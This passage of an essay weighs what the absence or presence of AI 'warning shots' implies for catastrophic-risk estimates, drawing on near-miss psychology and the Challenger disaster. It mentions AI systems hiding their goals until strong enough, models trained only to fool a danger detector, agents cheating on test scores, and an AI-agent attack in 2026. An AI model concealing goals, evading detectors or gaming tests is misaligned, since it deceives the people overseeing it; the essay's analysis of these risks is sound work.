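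A danger can also appear suddenly without an AI deliberately waiting for its chance. *Truth and Advantage*, a reply to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, describes an AI that gets better at working things out until it discovers something its developers did not want it to find. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere, and changed because its abilities improved. Some kinds of misuse also have no milder form. An AI that can nearly design a new pandemic virus may do no damage, but a slightly more capable one could help someone kill millions.

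An AI could hide its goals from the start only if it understood its situation and was patient before it was strong enough to do noticeable harm. It seems unlikely that every system would meet this condition. An AI that is bad at judging its chances will probably be caught, and the agents of 2026 were caught while pursuing only a test score. This is fairly good evidence that some misbehaviour comes before skilled concealment.

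The 2023–2025 record is weaker evidence that the warnings will continue. Developers try to train away the misbehaviour they see, which could leave behind misbehaviour they have missed. *People will try to make ASI*, an essay about superintelligence, warns that developers may train a model until their "danger detector light" turns off, having only taught the model to fool the detector. A fall in incidents after such training could mean that the model is safer or that it is harder to catch.

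### Four routes to catastrophe

Whether missing harms are reassuring depends on which route to catastrophe a person has in mind.

When people misuse AI, lesser harms should usually come before a catastrophe, because attackers differ in skill and do not coordinate their timing. The main exception is a weapon that causes almost no harm until it works, such as a contagious virus. The absence of AI-assisted massacres is therefore some evidence against a high risk from misuse, but it is weak evidence about the most dangerous weapons.

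Accidents with widely used AI should also start small, as car accidents do. This is less likely where there are only a few, very dangerous systems. Richards and colleagues think a flawed AI with control of nuclear weapons could kill millions without being superintelligent. Such a disaster would not follow a series of small nuclear wars, but it might follow near misses, which a count of deaths would leave out. In 1983 a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. *People will try to make ASI* recounts how the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm before he knew it was one.

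An AI takeover might follow failed attempts or come without warning. In either case, we would expect few serious harms in 2023–2025, because the AI of those years was clearly too weak to overpower humanity. The lack of such harms therefore barely affects the takeover part of an estimate of catastrophic risk.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another, slower route to catastrophe. Under its "accumulative hypothesis", many smaller harms gradually make society less able to cope, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. The paper contrasts this with a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligence causes abruptly.

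Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2035, after years of deepfakes, hacking, mass surveillance and unstable markets. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, and people who no longer trust the media or their governments riot. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier harms could have ended civilisation alone, but together they have left it unable to withstand the blackout.

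One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that countries now depend on one another much more, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted the whole world. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread everywhere, but the world recovered, partly because the same connections helped scientists develop vaccines and companies distribute them. The scenario also depends on an enormous cyberattack at the end, so part of its danger comes from a sudden event. Kasirzadeh sees no reason to think the slow route is less likely than the abrupt one, but gives no probability for either and says the hypothesis still needs testing with simulations.

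Slow accumulation is the only route on which early harms are part of the catastrophe itself, so their absence should count against it more than against the other routes. Some of these harms, such as fraud and fake sexual images, did spread quickly in 2023–2025, though election deepfakes seem to have changed few results. The record is therefore mixed evidence about this route, even though it contains no disaster.

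The table shows how the same record could affect each part of a 10% catastrophe estimate. Each likelihood ratio compares how likely the record is in a future with that kind of catastrophe to how likely it is in one without it. The numbers are invented, and the ratio for misuse gives the argument from missing harms more weight than it deserves.

| Route | Would lesser harms come first? | Estimate before | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after |
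|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Usually, but perhaps not with contagious weapons | 4% | 0.7 | 2.9% |
| Accident | Usually, though sometimes only as near misses | 1% | 0.7 | 0.7% |
| Takeover | Only if some systems act too early | 4% | 0.95 | 3.9% |
| Slow accumulation | Yes | 1% | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Total | | 10% | | 8.3% |

Misuse and takeover start equal in this example, but most of the fall in estimated risk comes from misuse. Someone worried mainly about terrorists therefore has more reason to lower their estimate than someone worried almost entirely about takeover, who should hardly change theirs.

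### How a missing warning shot could raise the risk

A small disaster is evidence of danger, but it can also change the danger by prompting people to act. A disaster that led governments to control AI properly might save far more people than it killed. Without such a disaster, governments might do nothing until it was too late. This may be why the concerned forecasters of 2023, after an hour's thought, said that escalating disasters would lower their estimates of the risk.

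The two effects change the risk estimate in opposite directions. The person in the earlier example finds a worried and a relaxed view of AI equally likely and puts the risk of catastrophe at 15.5%. The chance of a warning shot by 2025 was 20% on the worried view and 5% on the relaxed one. The next table shows how this person's estimate depends on how much the response to a warning shot would reduce the remaining risk on the worried view. In every row, the risk on that view still averages 30%.

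| Reduction in risk from the response | Estimate after a warning shot | Estimate after no warning shot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 14.3% |
| A quarter | 19.1% | 15.0% |
| A half | 13.5% | 15.8% |

If the response would halve the risk, a quiet record should slightly raise this person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. It makes them less worried that AI is dangerous, but more worried that nobody will prepare if it is. The two effects cancel out when the response reduces the risk by about 42%.

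A person can therefore say that the lack of disasters is bad news without repeating Earl Warren's mistake of treating an absence of sabotage as a sign of it, but only if they believe that people would respond very well to a warning. If the lack of disasters raises their estimate of the risk, some other outcome must lower it, so they should also accept that a warning shot followed by a good response would be reassuring.

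### How people learn from near misses

Psychologists have found that people often learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, failure or a near miss in which luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but gave significantly different ratings after a failure. They seem to have judged the manager by the result and ignored the luck.

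In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Similarly, a series of harmless AI incidents could make someone less willing to pay for precautions, even if they still put the probability of catastrophe at 10%.

Visible damage seems to counteract the effect. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told participants about a hurricane threat. Those who heard about an earlier near miss that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves than either those who heard about one with obvious bad effects or those who heard about none.

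People's response to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The study covered decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. The pattern held among people with different levels of expertise.

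These experiments involved familiar dangers, and most of the choices were hypothetical. A government responding to an AI incident has advisers, investigators and more time than the participants had. But the loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows that expert organisations can make the same mistake when lives are at stake.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. According to *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, managers at NASA and its contractor first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

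In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how NASA officials reassured themselves about O-ring erosion. On one flight, erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius. A test had shown that a ring failed when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answers that a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. He compares the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort about the next.

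The shuttle's safe flights were much weaker evidence about its risk than the erosion of its O-ring seals. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. All 24 flights before Challenger's last had returned safely, which was almost certain if the managers were right but also 79% likely if the engineers were. That likelihood ratio of 0.79 was too weak to justify dismissing the engineers' estimate, and the eroded seals were a good reason to take it seriously. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all and lost two, a rate much closer to the engineers' figure.

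Feynman's argument also supports people who expect warnings. He says that if the real risk of failure is not tiny, a reasonable number of flights will produce near failures. If AI systems resemble rockets in this way, warnings such as the cheating METR found in 2025 should appear before disasters. People who judged AI only by the damage it had done by then made the same mistake as NASA managers who counted safe flights and ignored damage to the O-rings.

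A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, found that those who decided to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings or that the contractor had at first advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The commission thought they would almost certainly have decided differently if they had known all the facts. OpenAI's failure to catch the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face was similar.

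### What the events of 2026 changed

*People will try to make ASI* gives several reasons to doubt that a warning would lead to a good response. People get used to new abilities quickly. Companies have invested too much to abandon a model that looks unsafe, and each country or company may treat a sign of danger as a reason to build ASI before its rivals do. The essay also cites setbacks to regulation. California's governor vetoed a bill on the largest AI models in 2024, and President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI.

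The companies, at least, responded to the July 2026 attack better than this account would predict. OpenAI paused some of its most valuable training, which no leading company had been willing to do in 2023. The legal response was much weaker, since none of the bills introduced in Congress is close to passing. Companies also kept releasing stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

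People disagreed about the attack much as Tinsley and colleagues would expect. OpenAI called it a warning shot, implying it could have been far worse. Others took comfort from how little damage it did. That would be reasonable if safeguards had limited the damage, but the agents' narrow aims and, in the British tests, luck did much to limit it.

The pressure for new laws may also fade. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports one field study and two laboratory experiments on failed terrorist attacks. As time passed, people saw less risk of similar attacks and came to believe that the failed one had been further from succeeding. A bill that needs months of public support may not survive this loss of interest, though changes to a company's monitoring software can.

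The measures taken so far seem unlikely to have cut the long-term risk by anywhere near the 42% needed in the example. If they have not, the events of 2026 should raise that person's estimate overall, and the lack of similar events before 2026 should have lowered it slightly. A strong international agreement could reverse both conclusions, because the response to the events would then lower the estimate by more than the events themselves raised it.
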